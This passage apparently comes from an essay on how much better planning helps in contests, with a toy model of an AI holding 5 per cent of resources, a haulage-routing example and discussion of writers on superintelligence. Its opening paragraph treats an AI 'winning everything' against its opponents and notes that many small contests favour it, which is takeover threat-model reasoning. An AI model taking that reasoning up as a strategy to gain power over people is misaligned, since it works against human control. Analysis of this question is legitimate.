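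Suppose the better planner is an AI that starts with 5 per cent of the resources. If the total is divided into 20 units, the AI has one, and its chance of winning everything is 19 per cent. If the total is divided into 200 smaller units, it has ten, and its chance is 87 per cent. An AI with no advantage in planning would win 5 per cent of the time in both cases. A side with fewer resources but better planning should therefore prefer many small contests, while its opponents should try to force a few large ones. The model overstates the AI's chances, because a side with 19 times the resources would usually win more of the individual rounds.

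### When a better plan is worth almost nothing

Some advantages neither compound nor win contests. For example, a haulage firm might spend $100 million a year on fuel and already have routes within 0.1 per cent of the shortest possible. Perfect routes would save it at most $100,000 a year, however intelligent the planner. Gwern argues that removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency would give a shipping company a major advantage, because profit margins are thin. He is right that thin margins magnify savings. If costs are 96 per cent of revenue, cutting them by 1 per cent raises profit by 24 per cent. But better routing can't cut this firm's costs by that much, because its routes are already so close to the shortest possible.

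The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* claims more broadly that many human problems have no vastly better solution. It adds that a small handicap can outweigh a huge difference in skill, such as when a superintelligent chess player has only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces.

Nobody has counted how often real rewards take each of these forms, and the frequencies can't be derived from the models. Estimating them would require records of many contests in which one side planned measurably better than the other, including the stakes, how much luck mattered and how soon the losers copied the winner.
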